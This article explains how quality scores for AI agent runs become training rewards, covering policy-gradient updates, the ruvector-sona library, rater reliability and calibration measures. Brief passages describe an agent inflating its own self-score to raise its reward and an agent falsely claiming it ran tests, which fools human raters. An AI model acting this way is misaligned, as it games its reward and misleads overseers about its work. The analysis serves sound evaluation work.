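# Quality scores for AI agent runs as a training reward: reliability, calibration and who gives the rating

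## What a quality score for an agent's run is and how it becomes a reward

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions as well as writing text. It searches the web, runs commands and edits files, then reads the results and chooses its next action. A run, or trajectory, is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the observations, actions, tool results and final answer. A quality score is a single number from 0 to 1 that a person or an automated system assigns to a whole run. Developers can use these scores to compare agents or sort logs. They can also train an agent on them, in which case the score becomes a reward, the quantity that a reinforcement learning method tries to increase. The agent's later behaviour then shifts towards whatever scored highly.

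A run also has an outcome, which is whether the agent accomplished the task. A check independent of the score can establish this. If the task is to fix a bug in a program, the check might be a set of tests that the agent never saw. The score is a judgement about the run. It may match the outcome closely, loosely or hardly at all, and it may not even be meant to measure it. A score of 0.8 could mean that there is an 80 per cent chance the agent succeeded, that it completed four-fifths of the work, or that it seemed competent overall, and the software that collects the scores rarely requires anyone to specify which.

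### From a number to a change in behaviour

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An agent's actions are made of tokens, so the model also assigns a probability to every action it could take. In reinforcement learning, this assignment of probabilities is called the policy. The model draws its actions at random from the policy, so two attempts at the same task differ. Policy-gradient methods use this variation by scoring each attempt and slightly adjusting the model's parameters to make the actions in well-scored attempts more probable.

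The obstacle is that a reward has no slope. Nobody can compute how a thumbs-up would change if one parameter moved by a thousandth. The glossary entry Envisioning's *policy gradient* gives the way round it, which goes back to REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams introduced in 1992. The probability of the actions does have a slope, so the method follows that and lets the reward decide how far to go. One update looks like this:

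change in parameters = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the run

The last factor is the direction in which a small step makes this run more likely. The software manual page *REINFORCE* explains that, for text, the log-probability of the whole is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The middle factor depends on the quality score. The update makes the run more likely if this factor is positive and less likely if it is negative.

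Without a baseline, scores between 0 and 1 never produce a negative update, so any run that scores above 0, even a poor one, is pushed towards higher probability. The method still works on average because good runs are pushed harder and probabilities must add up to one, so bad runs become less likely. But learning is noisy and slow. Subtracting a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected reward, reduces the noise and pushes down the probability of below-average runs.

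Implementations differ in how they get the baseline. PyTorch's *ReinforceTrainer* uses a critic, a second network that estimates it. The manual page on REINFORCE recommends a rolling baseline, with a separate one for each game and each player's role. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) takes the baseline from a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent tries a task four times and scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6, so the four runs count as +0.3, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.3. GRPO usually then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, about 0.25, which gives roughly +1.2, +0.8, −0.8 and −1.2. Training makes the first two runs more likely and the last two less likely. If all four had scored 0.9, every difference would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the group.

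The source of a score doesn't affect this calculation, so a 0.9 from a test suite has the same effect on training as a 0.9 the agent gave itself.

### One interface in detail

The open-source library ruvector-sona is a concrete example in which the path from score to update is short enough to follow line by line. SONA stands for Self-Optimizing Neural Architecture. The library works alongside a router, a program that decides which language model should answer a query, and adapts to feedback while the system is running. It updates a low-rank adapter, a small add-on matrix that transforms the query's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the text), and leaves the language models unchanged. This is much more modest than training an agent with GRPO, but in both cases the caller supplies a run and a score. The README claims large gains in speed and quality, but supports them only with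 the developers' own benchmarks.

In the Rust library documented in Docs.rs' *ruvector-sona 0.1.5*, the calling code opens a trajectory (the record of a run), adds steps to it and closes it with a score. The quick-start example uses a score of 0.85, on a scale where 0.0 is "bad" and 1.0 is "perfect". The function that closes the trajectory, in Docs.rs' *ruvector_sona/engine.rs*, accepts the trajectory and one unlabelled number.

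The README's tutorials show where the number might come from. A thumbs-up becomes 0.9 in two of them and 0.95 in two others, while a diagram elsewhere in the README gives it 0.85. A thumbs-down becomes 0.2, except in the first tutorial, where it is 0.3. In the older README in Docs.rs' *ruvector-sona 0.1.2*, a user's request for a new answer becomes 0.4. A programmer sets these constants by hand, so two applications whose users behave identically could send quite different rewards.

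In a router example in the 0.1.2 README, the response object supplies its own quality score, and the program closes the run with that score. A few lines later, the same example converts a user's click into a score of 0.9 or 0.2. Both scores are decimals on the same scale, though the first comes from the system and the second from a person.

The stored record doesn't identify the rater. According to Docs.rs' *ruvector_sona/types.rs*, the source file that defines the data structures in version 0.1.1, a trajectory holds only an identifier, the query embedding, the steps, the final score, the time taken, the model route and the context used. The learning signal that the library derives from a run has a field for free-form tags, but the function that builds the signal leaves it empty. A new record also starts with a score of 0.0, so an unrated run looks the same as one that a rater scored 0.0.

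The same file contains the update rule:

1. The code averages the rewards of the individual steps in the run. The caller supplies these when adding each step, and they are separate from the final score.
2. It subtracts that average from each step's reward, multiplies the step's activations (a list of internal values recorded at that step) by the difference, and adds up the results.
3. It rescales the sum to length one. This is the direction of the update.
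4. It multiplies the direction by the final score.

One of the library's tests uses a run with two steps. The first has a reward of 0.8 and an activation of 0.5 in each of 64 positions, and the second has a reward of 0.9 and an activation of 0.6 in each position. The average reward is 0.85, so the steps are weighted by −0.05 and +0.05, and the weighted activations add up to 0.005 in each position. Rescaling turns that into 0.125. Multiplying by the test's final score of 0.85 gives an update of about 0.106 in each position. With a thumbs-down of 0.2, the update would be 0.025, which is still positive.

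So a bad score weakens an update but never reverses it. A comment in the code describes the method as REINFORCE with a baseline, but the baseline is the average of the steps within one run, and the library applies it only to the step rewards, not to the final score. If the library had subtracted a typical final score, such as 0.6, a thumbs-down of 0.2 would have counted as −0.4 and reversed the update. The usual defence of REINFORCE without a baseline does not apply either, because it depends on probabilities adding up to one. This rule adds up activations, and increasing one activation need not decrease another.

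The step rewards therefore matter more than the final score, but the README covers them only briefly. Several tutorials pass a constant 0.8, and the quick-start example passes 0.9 under a comment that mentions the system's confidence. If a developer does use confidence as the step reward, that confidence determines the direction of learning, and the user's rating determines only the size of the update. In a single-step run, the only reward equals the average, so the difference is zero and the rule produces no update, whatever rating the user gives. The first tutorial simulates 100 interactions of this kind, and their ratings would change nothing through this rule. The final score does have a second use, since the library also groups runs into patterns and keeps an average quality for each.

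All this assumes that the adapter applies the scaling as the file defines it. Docs.rs' *ruvector_sona/types.rs* for version 0.1.5 and the source in Docs.rs' *ruvector-sona 0.1.9* contain the same calculation, but the default quality threshold changed. According to the 0.1.5 README, scores below the threshold, then 0.3 by default, do not trigger learning. Version 0.1.9 lowers the default to 0.15, so a thumbs-down of 0.2 now clears it. The threshold may never have affected the immediate update, however. The code in Docs.rs' *ruvector-sona 0.1.8* that receives a finished run passes it to the adapter without checking the score, and a comment beside the new default mentions patterns forming earlier, which suggests that the threshold governs the pattern store. On either reading, a run that the user disliked is slightly reinforced or has no effect, but is never discouraged.

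The 0.1.2 README lists a function for "negative" signals, which might have supplied the missing reversal, but the data-structure files of 0.1.1, 0.1.5 and 0.1.9 contain no such function. Those files state the range from 0 to 1 only in a comment, so a caller could reverse the update by setting a score of −0.5, which is outside the documented range. Docs.rs' *ruvector-sona 0.2.0* shows that a newer release has a file of the same name, but not what rule that file contains.

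### Who can supply the score

The interface accepts a number from anyone, so the developer decides who gives it. The six usual candidates differ a good deal in how much of the run they can see.

| Supplier | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The acting agent | Its own actions, tool results and working notes, as far as they still fit in its context | Hidden tests; effects it never looked for |
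| A second call to the same model | Whatever the developer passes on, from the final answer alone to the full record | Anything the developer leaves out; hidden tests |
| Another model | The same material as a second call would get | Anything the developer leaves out; hidden tests |
| One human | The final answer, and the log if there is one and time to read it | Most of a long run, in practice |
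| Several humans | The same material, which each person reads separately | The same parts of a long run, unless they divide the reading |
| A verifier (a program or reference answer that establishes the outcome) | The result: an answer, a file, a program's behaviour | How the agent got there; anything the check does not cover |

A score is a self-score whether it comes from the acting agent or from a second call to the same model. The second call starts without the history of the attempt, which may help it spot a mistake, but it has the same training and presumably many of the same blind spots. A different model used as the judge (a language model that scores a run or an answer) at least has different training.

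The information a developer gives any judge can affect its rating. *Agent Trajectory*, from an old version of the documentation for LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, describes an evaluator that receives the user's request, the agent's final answer and the steps in between, and returns a written assessment with a score from 0 to 1. In its example, the agent had to name an actress's boyfriend and raise his current age to the power of 0.23. The assessment included the criticism that the agent had assumed the age without looking it up, and the judge rated the run 3 out of 5, which the software converted to 0.5. When the developer also supplied the list of tools the agent could use, the assessment of the same run included the same criticism, but the rating rose to 4 out of 5 and the score to 0.75.

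This example shows that a score can move by a quarter of the scale while the run stays the same. It cannot show what caused the change, because it is only one run scored twice, and the judge's wording might have varied between calls even without the tool list. The judge's criteria were whether the answer was helpful, whether the order of tools was logical and whether the agent took too many steps. A tidy run with a wrong answer could do well on most of those criteria. The judge flagged the age as possibly wrong but had no way to check it.

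Human raters have a similar problem. A user who clicks thumbs up or down has seen the reply but perhaps none of the tool calls behind it. An expert who reads the whole log sees far more, but few projects can afford that for every run. Having several people rate a run costs even more, but their disagreements provide information that one person's score can't.

A verifier is the only supplier in the table designed to establish the outcome, though it may use the least information about the run. Tests can miss faults, and many useful tasks, such as writing a report or planning a trip, have no test at all, which is why the other five suppliers are used.

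### Ten runs

The table below shows ten attempts by one agent to fix the same bug in a program. Hidden tests determine whether each attempt succeeded, and only the first three did. The agent scored each of its own runs, and two people, A and B, scored them separately. All the numbers are invented.

| Run | Outcome | Self-score | Human A | Human B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
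| 2 | success | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | success | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | failure | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 5 | failure | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 6 | failure | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 7 | failure | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 8 | failure | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 9 | failure | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | failure | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A developer could train an agent on any of the three columns of scores without changing them, and the agent would learn something different from each. Before using one, the developer should ask three questions about it.

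Two raters may score the same run differently. Raters A and B both gave run 2 a score of 0.9, but their scores for run 3 differed by 0.4. If the score depends that much on who is rating, the agent is partly learning what the rater prefers.

The agent gave itself a score of 0.90 on each of three runs, but only one of them succeeded. If the score was meant as a probability of success, it looks far too high, though three runs are too few to be sure.

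Raters also differ in whether they gain from giving a high score. Nothing in the example suggests that A and B do. The agent does when the score it gives itself becomes its reward, because a 0.95 on run 4, which failed, gives it the same reward as a 0.95 on run 1.

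## Whether two raters would give the same score

Disagreements like the one between A and B over run 3 in the ten-run table lower inter-rater reliability, which is how much raters agree on scores for the same runs, beyond what chance would produce.

Scores can be reliable without being accurate. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as a pass, A passes runs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and B passes runs 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9, so they agree on seven of the ten runs. But they both passed runs 4 and 7, which failed the hidden tests. Perhaps both found the agent's explanation convincing and neither ran the program. Low reliability, however, does limit accuracy. When two raters disagree about whether a run succeeded, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 30 per cent of runs, their average error rate is at least 15 per cent.

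### What makes scores differ

The usual statistical model treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + effect of the run + leniency of the rater + this rater's reaction to this run + noise

If the parts are independent, the variance of the scores is the sum of their four variances. A developer wants a reward that depends only on the run.

| Source of variance | Example | What it takes to isolate it |
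|---|---|---|
| Run | Most raters think run 2 is better than run 10 | Several raters for each run |
| Rater leniency | One rater scores everything 0.2 higher than the others do | Several raters who score the same runs |
| Rater-by-run disagreement | A forgives untidy code and B does not, so they differ on untidy runs only | Several raters, each of whom scores the same run more than once |
| Noise | A would give the same run 0.6 today and 0.5 next week | The same rater scoring the same run more than once |

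With one rating per run, a developer can't separate differences between raters from differences between runs. Suppose A had scored only runs 1 to 5 and B only runs 6 to 10. A's average would have been 0.68 and B's 0.40. Either A is more generous or the first five runs were better, and the developer couldn't tell which from the ten scores. In fact, both people scored all ten runs, and their averages were 0.48 and 0.45, so they are about equally lenient and nearly all of the gap came from differences between the runs.

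Having one rater score every run doesn't help. That rater's leniency shifts every score by the same amount, and their personal reactions and lapses look just like differences between runs.

In the full table, A and B agree on the average but differ by 0.3 or more on five runs. These gaps could be stable differences of opinion or noise, and only repeat ratings by the same person would show which. Leniency is easier to isolate because it only requires raters to score the same runs. *LocalLSTC* (Li, Paik and Sui, 2026) used this design to check a language model's labels for why desktop agents had failed. Two researchers independently labelled the same 185 runs without knowing which of five agent systems had produced each one. Hiding the system matters because raters who both expect one system to do better could agree for that reason alone.

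### Measures for pass or fail

Raw agreement is the share of runs on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand but hard to interpret, since two people who passed runs by tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each answer. With a pass mark of 0.5, A passes 50% of the runs and B passes 60%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a run with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and both would fail it with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so chance agreement is 0.5. They agreed on 70% of the runs, which gives a kappa of (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss's kappa applies the same idea to more than two raters.

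When one answer is rare, kappa can be low even if raters usually agree, because chance agreement is then very high. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, although its annotators judged documents found by search systems, not agent runs. One question was whether a document fully met the searcher's need on its own. Only 11.8 per cent of the answers were yes, and kappa was 0.411, which implies that pairs of annotators agreed about 88 per cent of the time. If yes and no had been equally common, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.75.

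Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, depends less on how common each answer is, and on these answers it was 0.846. The annotators usually agreed about the many incomplete documents but often disagreed about the few complete ones. The same figures imply that when one annotator said yes, a second said yes only about 48 per cent of the time, so the high AC1 does not show that kappa was misleading. Raters of an agent that rarely succeeds face the same problem, and the rare successes are what the agent most needs to learn from. A developer should therefore look at raw agreement and kappa together with the share of each answer, and preferably at how often a second rater confirms a pass.

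### Measures for scores between 0 and 1

Ordinary kappa treats scores of 0.8 and 0.9 as a complete disagreement, just like scores of 0.1 and 0.9. Krippendorff's alpha takes the size of the difference into account:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference. The average squared difference between A's and B's scores for the same run is 0.055. For two scores picked at random from all twenty, it is 0.154. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.055 / 0.154, or about 0.64. Alpha also works with categories or ranks, any number of raters and missing ratings, so it is convenient when each person has rated a different selection of runs.

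The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses reliability as a share of variance. In the version written ICC(1,1), the first 1 indicates that the calculation does not separate leniency from the other kinds of rater error, so it suits projects in which different people rate different runs. The second 1 means that the result describes a single rating. With n runs and k ratings of each:

ICC(1,1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

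MSB is the mean square between runs, which grows when the runs' average scores are far apart. MSW is the mean square within runs, which grows when raters give the same run different scores. For A and B the calculation goes as follows:

1. Average the two scores for each run. This gives 0.65 for run 1, 0.90 for run 2 and so on, with an overall mean of 0.465.
2. Square each average's distance from 0.465 and add up the results, which gives 0.595. Multiply by the two ratings and divide by n − 1 = 9. MSB is 0.132.
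3. Square the difference between A and B on each run, halve it and add up the results, which gives 0.275. Divide by the ten runs. MSW is 0.0275.
4. ICC(1,1) is (0.132 − 0.0275) / (0.132 + 0.0275), or about 0.66.

So roughly two-thirds of the variance in a single score comes from differences between runs, and one-third from the rater or noise. The typical error in one rating is the square root of MSW, about 0.17. But ten runs are far too few for a firm estimate, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for this ICC is about 0.12 to 0.90.

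The ICC also depends on which runs a developer includes. For runs 5 to 10 alone it falls to 0.47, even though A and B disagree slightly less on those runs than on the full ten. Those runs are more alike, so a similar amount of rater error makes up more of the variance. The ICC will therefore tend to be higher for a mixture of easy and hard tasks than for repeated attempts at the same task. GRPO compares only attempts at the same task, so a developer who uses it should measure reliability on such attempts.

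Averaging several ratings cancels some of the error. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of a mean of k ratings from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.66, the mean of two raters has a reliability of 0.79 and the mean of three has 0.85. Reaching 0.9 would take five raters, because each extra rater adds less than the one before. ICC(1,k) measures the reliability of the mean directly, as (MSB − MSW) / MSB. For A and B this gives 0.79, the same as the value predicted from r for two raters.

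The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If A and B both believe an agent's false claim that it ran the tests, averaging their scores does not remove the error. Adding a third rater who also believes the claim makes the mean look more reliable without making it more accurate. Copies of one language model are especially likely to share errors.

### How far people agree about agent runs

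Trained annotators usually agree well on whether an agent completed its task. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs in which agents operated Android apps. Two to four annotators, from a group of nine graduate students, independently marked each run as a success or failure. On average, pairs agreed 88.4 per cent of the time. After the annotators discussed their disagreements, 52.8 per cent of the runs counted as successes. If individual annotators passed runs at about that rate, chance agreement was about 50 per cent and kappa was about 0.77. Raw agreement was almost the same on the document study's completeness question, but kappa there was 0.411.

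The annotators saw the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning. Reading the same account of what the agent thought it had done could make them agree more without making their scores more accurate.

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied whether desktop agents notice and repair their own earlier mistakes. Ten graduate students in AI labelled the runs, and for three of the agents a second person independently labelled a 30 per cent sample. The two labellers of each run agreed on whether the agent had fully completed the task 97.7 per cent of the time for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (kappa 0.88), 89.2 per cent for EvoCUA-32B (0.77) and 98.6 per cent for OpenCUA-72B (0.86).

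There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. For Qwen and EvoCUA, the human-human figures are identical to the paper's figures for humans against a model judge. This could be a coincidence, but the paper doesn't explain it and may have reported one comparison twice. The OpenCUA figure isn't duplicated in this way, but it implies that only about one verdict in twenty was a pass, so disagreement over a few more successes would have lowered kappa considerably.

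Agreement was highest in a study that asked raters narrower questions. *VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had language models control a simulated robot arm. A physics check determined whether each attempt succeeded, and three annotators answered nine yes-or-no questions about the model's behaviour, such as whether it located the target or noticed an error. The annotators were unanimous on 95.7 per cent of the labels, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.942.

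All of these people were annotators who had instructions and a record of the run. Users who click thumbs up after reading a reply have neither, and might agree with each other much less than the annotators did.

### How far model judges agree with people

Using the same mobile runs, Wang and colleagues tested six ways of setting up a language model as a judge, each with five models. The judges' verdicts matched the final human label on 76.4 to 90.9 per cent of runs. Within a single method, changing the model shifted accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

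The best judge matched the label annotators settled on after discussion 90.9 per cent of the time, while pairs of people agreed with each other 88.4 per cent of the time. These figures can't be compared directly, because either person in a pair can be wrong. If annotators err independently and equally often, and discussion settles on the right answer, 88.4 per cent agreement means that a single annotator is right about 94 per cent of the time. On those assumptions, the best judge is slightly less accurate than one trained annotator.

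*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar check on 128 runs of Claude Opus 4.6 doing tasks on a simulated iPhone. GPT-5.4 Mini, as the judge, agreed with human annotators on 89 per cent of runs, with a kappa of 0.77. With this many runs, kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.11.

Kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 across the four annotators. They rated between 26 and 47 runs each, which adds up to exactly 128, so it appears that only one person rated each run. That makes it impossible to tell whether the annotator with the lowest kappa was careless, had a different idea of success, or just received more borderline runs. For the same reason, there is no figure for agreement between humans, so we can't tell whether 0.77 is close to the best any judge could do.

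A judge's instructions also affect how lenient it is. In another version, the judge looked at each screenshot separately, and a criterion counted as met if any one screenshot seemed to show it. Kappa fell to 0.61. On average, this judge gave runs 83 per cent of the available criteria, compared with 70 per cent from the humans. It wrongly accepted 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the judge that saw the whole run.

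Jang and colleagues also gave the Opus runs to other judges. Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.79 and GPT-5 mini 0.72. The two judges from the acting model's family scored somewhat lower, at 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.6 itself and 0.67 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4, a larger model than the standard judge, had the lowest kappa, 0.51, because it was much too strict. It failed 27 runs that the humans had passed and passed only one that they had failed.

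The pattern was similar on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini. That model's verdicts on its own runs had a kappa of 0.60 and Gemini's had 0.66, but the difference is far too small to be meaningful with so few runs. On a larger set of runs by two GPT models, Gemini passed slightly more runs than the GPT judge did in all four comparisons, which is some evidence against self-preference in this setting. These results give no reason to expect a judge from the agent's own model family to agree better with people.

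In the recovery study, Hu and colleagues compared a model judge with humans on 80 tasks and found a kappa of 0.818. The judge was again stricter than the humans, and in all five disagreements it failed a task that they had passed.

### Are graded scores less reliable than pass or fail?

Giving a quality score between 0 and 1 is harder than giving a verdict, so raters might agree on it less. The document study seems to support this. Its 46 paid annotators graded 2,268 documents from 0 to 4, with at least three annotators per document. For a single annotator's grade, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.571, below the level Krippendorff treats as reliable. The mean grade of a panel had a reliability, ICC(1,k), of 0.802. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.80 for three raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.571, so averaging explains the whole improvement.

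The alpha of 0.571 is lower than the kappas of 0.77 and above for success on agent runs, but the studies differ in far more than the scale. Judging whether a document is useful to a searcher is more subjective than checking whether an agent set an alarm for 6:45. The raters, their instructions and the mix of items also differed, and alpha gives partial credit for near misses, which kappa does not.

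Comparisons within a single study are more informative, and they suggest the opposite. The annotators whose grades had an alpha of 0.571 had a kappa of only 0.411 on the yes-or-no question about completeness. Schmidt and colleagues also used each annotator's grades to work out which of two search systems that annotator favoured. Pairs of annotators agreed on this two-way choice 72.1 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.421. The kappas are not strictly comparable with alpha, but they give no sign that reducing a judgement to two options made it more reliable.

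The iPhone study allows a closer comparison because it gave the same runs both a pass-or-fail verdict and a graded score, the fraction of criteria met. Each task had 8.4 criteria on average. The rank correlation between the human and the model judge was 0.77 for verdicts and 0.86 for fractions. Two raters' scores can correlate well even if one is more lenient, but here the human's and the judge's fractions differed by only 0.10 on average. The annotator who agreed least with the judge on verdicts, with a kappa of 0.64, agreed with it most on individual criteria, at 0.72. Jang and colleagues suggest that the disagreements over verdicts came from borderline runs that met most but not all of the criteria. If one rater thinks a run is 85 per cent complete and another thinks it is 95 per cent complete, their graded scores differ only slightly, but one may fail the run and the other pass it.

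So the evidence doesn't support a general claim that graded scores are less reliable, but it doesn't show that the usual kind of quality score is reliable either. That score is a single judgement, such as a 0.8 typed after skimming a log, while the fraction of criteria met combines about eight judgements and so benefits from averaging. None of these studies had two people independently score whole agent runs from 0 to 1 without a checklist. I would guess that such scores are less reliable than checklist scores.

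Agreement between raters may depend more on what the question asks than on the number of possible answers. In the iPhone study, the judge and the humans never disagreed about whether the agent had tapped or selected something, though there were only 27 such criteria. They disagreed on 15.1 per cent of the criteria about what the agent had reported. The near-perfect agreement in the robot study also came from questions about specific behaviour.

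### Keeping the rater's name with the score

Three annotators labelled each behaviour in the robot study, and their majority vote became the final label. Twelve models made 280 attempts each, and at least six questions applied to every attempt, so there were more than 20,000 final labels. The annotators split two to one on 4.3 per cent of them, or more than 850.

Fleiss's kappa would be 0.942 whether the same annotator was the odd one out in all of those splits or each annotator was the odd one out in a third of them, because it is calculated only from the number of votes for each answer. The two cases need different remedies. An annotator who is always in the minority may have misunderstood a question and may need new instructions, while evenly spread splits suggest that the questions are unclear or that some attempts are hard to judge. A developer can distinguish the two cases only if the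 records include the annotators' names. If the records hold only the majority label, a two-to-one vote looks the same as a unanimous one.

Some projects discard contested cases. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of model judges to assess an agent's next step for risk awareness, type of action and safety, and excluded outputs from its main analyses when the panel reached no majority. This is reasonable for a clean comparison between agents, but a developer who did the same with training data would remove the hardest runs and could overestimate how reliable the remaining scores are.

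Anonymous records lose even more information when scores range from 0 to 1. If rater C scores everything 0.2 higher than the others do, a developer who knows which scores came from C can subtract 0.2. To estimate that difference, the developer must either have other people score some of C's runs too, or give C a random selection of runs so that C's higher average can't be explained by better work. Without rater names, the developer can't make this correction, and some runs get a higher reward because C rated them.

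ruvector-sona doesn't record the rater, so a developer would have to store this information elsewhere. A separate table listing the run, rater, score and date for each rating would be enough. If the rater is a model, the table should record the exact model and its instructions, since changing either can alter the verdicts as much as changing a human rater would. Two independent ratings for a random sample of runs, like the 30 per cent in the recovery study, are enough to estimate reliability, provided the sample includes a reasonable number of both successes and failures.

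## Whether a score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of success

Two raters who both give a run 0.8 can both be wrong. A developer has to compare their scores with outcomes to find out, and what counts as wrong depends on whether the raters meant 0.8 as a probability of success, a fraction of the task completed or a general grade of quality.

### A half-finished task

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight, book a hotel, enter both in a calendar and email the itinerary to a colleague. The agent books a cheap direct flight and a good hotel, but it can't open the calendar. It stops and truthfully reports that the last two tasks aren't done.

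A rater who gives the probability of success should answer about 0.01, because the task isn't finished. One who counts completed jobs should answer 0.5. One who grades merit might give 0.7 for sensible bookings and an honest report, or 0.3 because the colleague is still waiting. None of them has made a mistake, but the agent would learn quite different things about stopping halfway depending on which score was used as its reward.

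The gap between probability and fraction is large on real tasks too. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim from messy receipts, with an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum thinking, completed only 20.6 per cent of the tasks but had an average partial score of 54.8 per cent. A later model, described in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), completed 21.2 per cent and had an average partial score of 53.3 per cent. Both figures come from the same task scores. *RSIAgent* (2026) explains that the partial figure is the average score, and the completion rate is the share of tasks that scored exactly 1. Anyone who mistook the partial scores for probabilities would expect these models to complete more than half of the tasks, when they completed about a fifth.

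Strictly, only probabilities can be calibrated. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) defines scores for whole runs as calibrated if, for every value c from 0 to 1, the share of runs scoring c that succeed is about c. So about 80 per cent of the runs that score 0.8 should succeed. This test doesn't apply to a score that measures the fraction of a task completed. The travel task is half done, so a rater who gives it 0.5 is right about that run, however many similar runs succeed.

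To score the fraction of a task completed, someone must list the task's parts and fix their weights beforehand. If the parts were weighted by the money spent, the travel agent would have earned nearly full marks. In OSWorld 2.0, two people completed each task and checked that the checkpoints covered the main workflow with balanced weights.

Merit needs written anchors, which describe what particular points on the scale mean. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses them for the related judgement of how incomplete a user's request is. On that scale, 0 means the request leaves nothing open, 0.5 means it omits at least one likely preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. For merit, a developer could define 0.5 as "usable after the user repairs one part". Anchors give raters a common standard, but the resulting grade is still not a probability.

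A developer can do that by asking a yes-or-no question instead of rating merit. In the document study from the previous section, Schmidt and colleagues had a model judge answer five such questions about each document, from whether its topic was related to the search to whether it treated the topic in depth. Every search used the same questions, so the scores shared a scale. They then tested how well the scores matched the probability that a human annotator would call a document useful or better. The average gap between score and observed frequency was 0.054. This measures calibration to annotators' opinions, but an agent's run can please annotators without accomplishing the task.

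### Measuring calibration and discrimination

From here on, a score means a probability of success, and an outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. To draw one, a developer sorts the runs into bins by score, for example 0.8 to 0.9, and plots each bin's success rate against its average score. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because the runs succeeded less often than their scores implied.

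Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (runs in bin / all runs) × |success rate in bin − average score in bin|

The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the average squared distance between score and outcome:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. The Brier score penalises confident mistakes more heavily: a score of 0.95 on a failed run adds 0.90 to the total before averaging, while a score of 0.5 adds 0.25. A rater gets the best expected Brier score by reporting its true estimate of the chance of success, so the Brier score can also serve as a reward for honest scoring.

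Discrimination is how well the scores separate successes from failures, whatever their level. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure:

AUROC = (pairs in which the success scored higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

An AUROC of 1 means that every success scored higher than every failure, while random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a rater who gives every success 0.02 and every failure 0.01 discriminates perfectly even though the scores are very badly calibrated.

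### The ten runs again

In the ten-run table, three runs succeeded and seven failed. The next table gives the measures for the agent's self-scores and both people's scores, with bins 0.1 wide for the ECE. It also includes the self-scores with 0.56 subtracted from each, and the scores of an imaginary rater who always answers 0.30.

| Scores | Mean score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
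| Self-scores | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.505 | 0.71 |
| Self-scores minus 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.191 | 0.71 |
| Always 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Human A | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.134 | 0.95 |
| Human B | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.265 | 0.62 |

The agent's average self-score was 0.86, but its success rate was 0.30, so it was overconfident by 0.56. In the reliability diagram, its runs would form three points: a success rate of 0 at an average score of 0.70, 0.25 at 0.825, and 0.40 at 0.92. Higher scores went with more success, but all three points are far below the diagonal.

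The AUROC of 0.71 measures how well the scores ranked successes above failures. There are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of a success and a failure. The success scored higher in 13 of them and tied in four, and a tie counts as half, which gives 15 / 21. Random scores would do at least this well roughly one time in five, so ten runs are too few to show that the agent can rank its own runs better than chance.

Subtracting 0.56 from every score doesn't change their order, so AUROC stays the same. The Brier score falls by 0.56², or 0.314, because a constant error adds its own square to the average. Most of the original 0.505 therefore came from scores that were too high on average. The remaining 0.191 is only slightly better than the 0.210 of the rater who always answers 0.30. The correction also benefits from hindsight, since the 0.56 was calculated from the same ten outcomes.

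A's scores are the most useful in the table. A ranked 20 of the 21 pairs correctly, and the only mistake was scoring the failed run 4 above the successful run 3. A also had the lowest Brier score, despite being somewhat overconfident. B was about as lenient as A, and their scores were moderately reliable, but B did worse than the constant answer.

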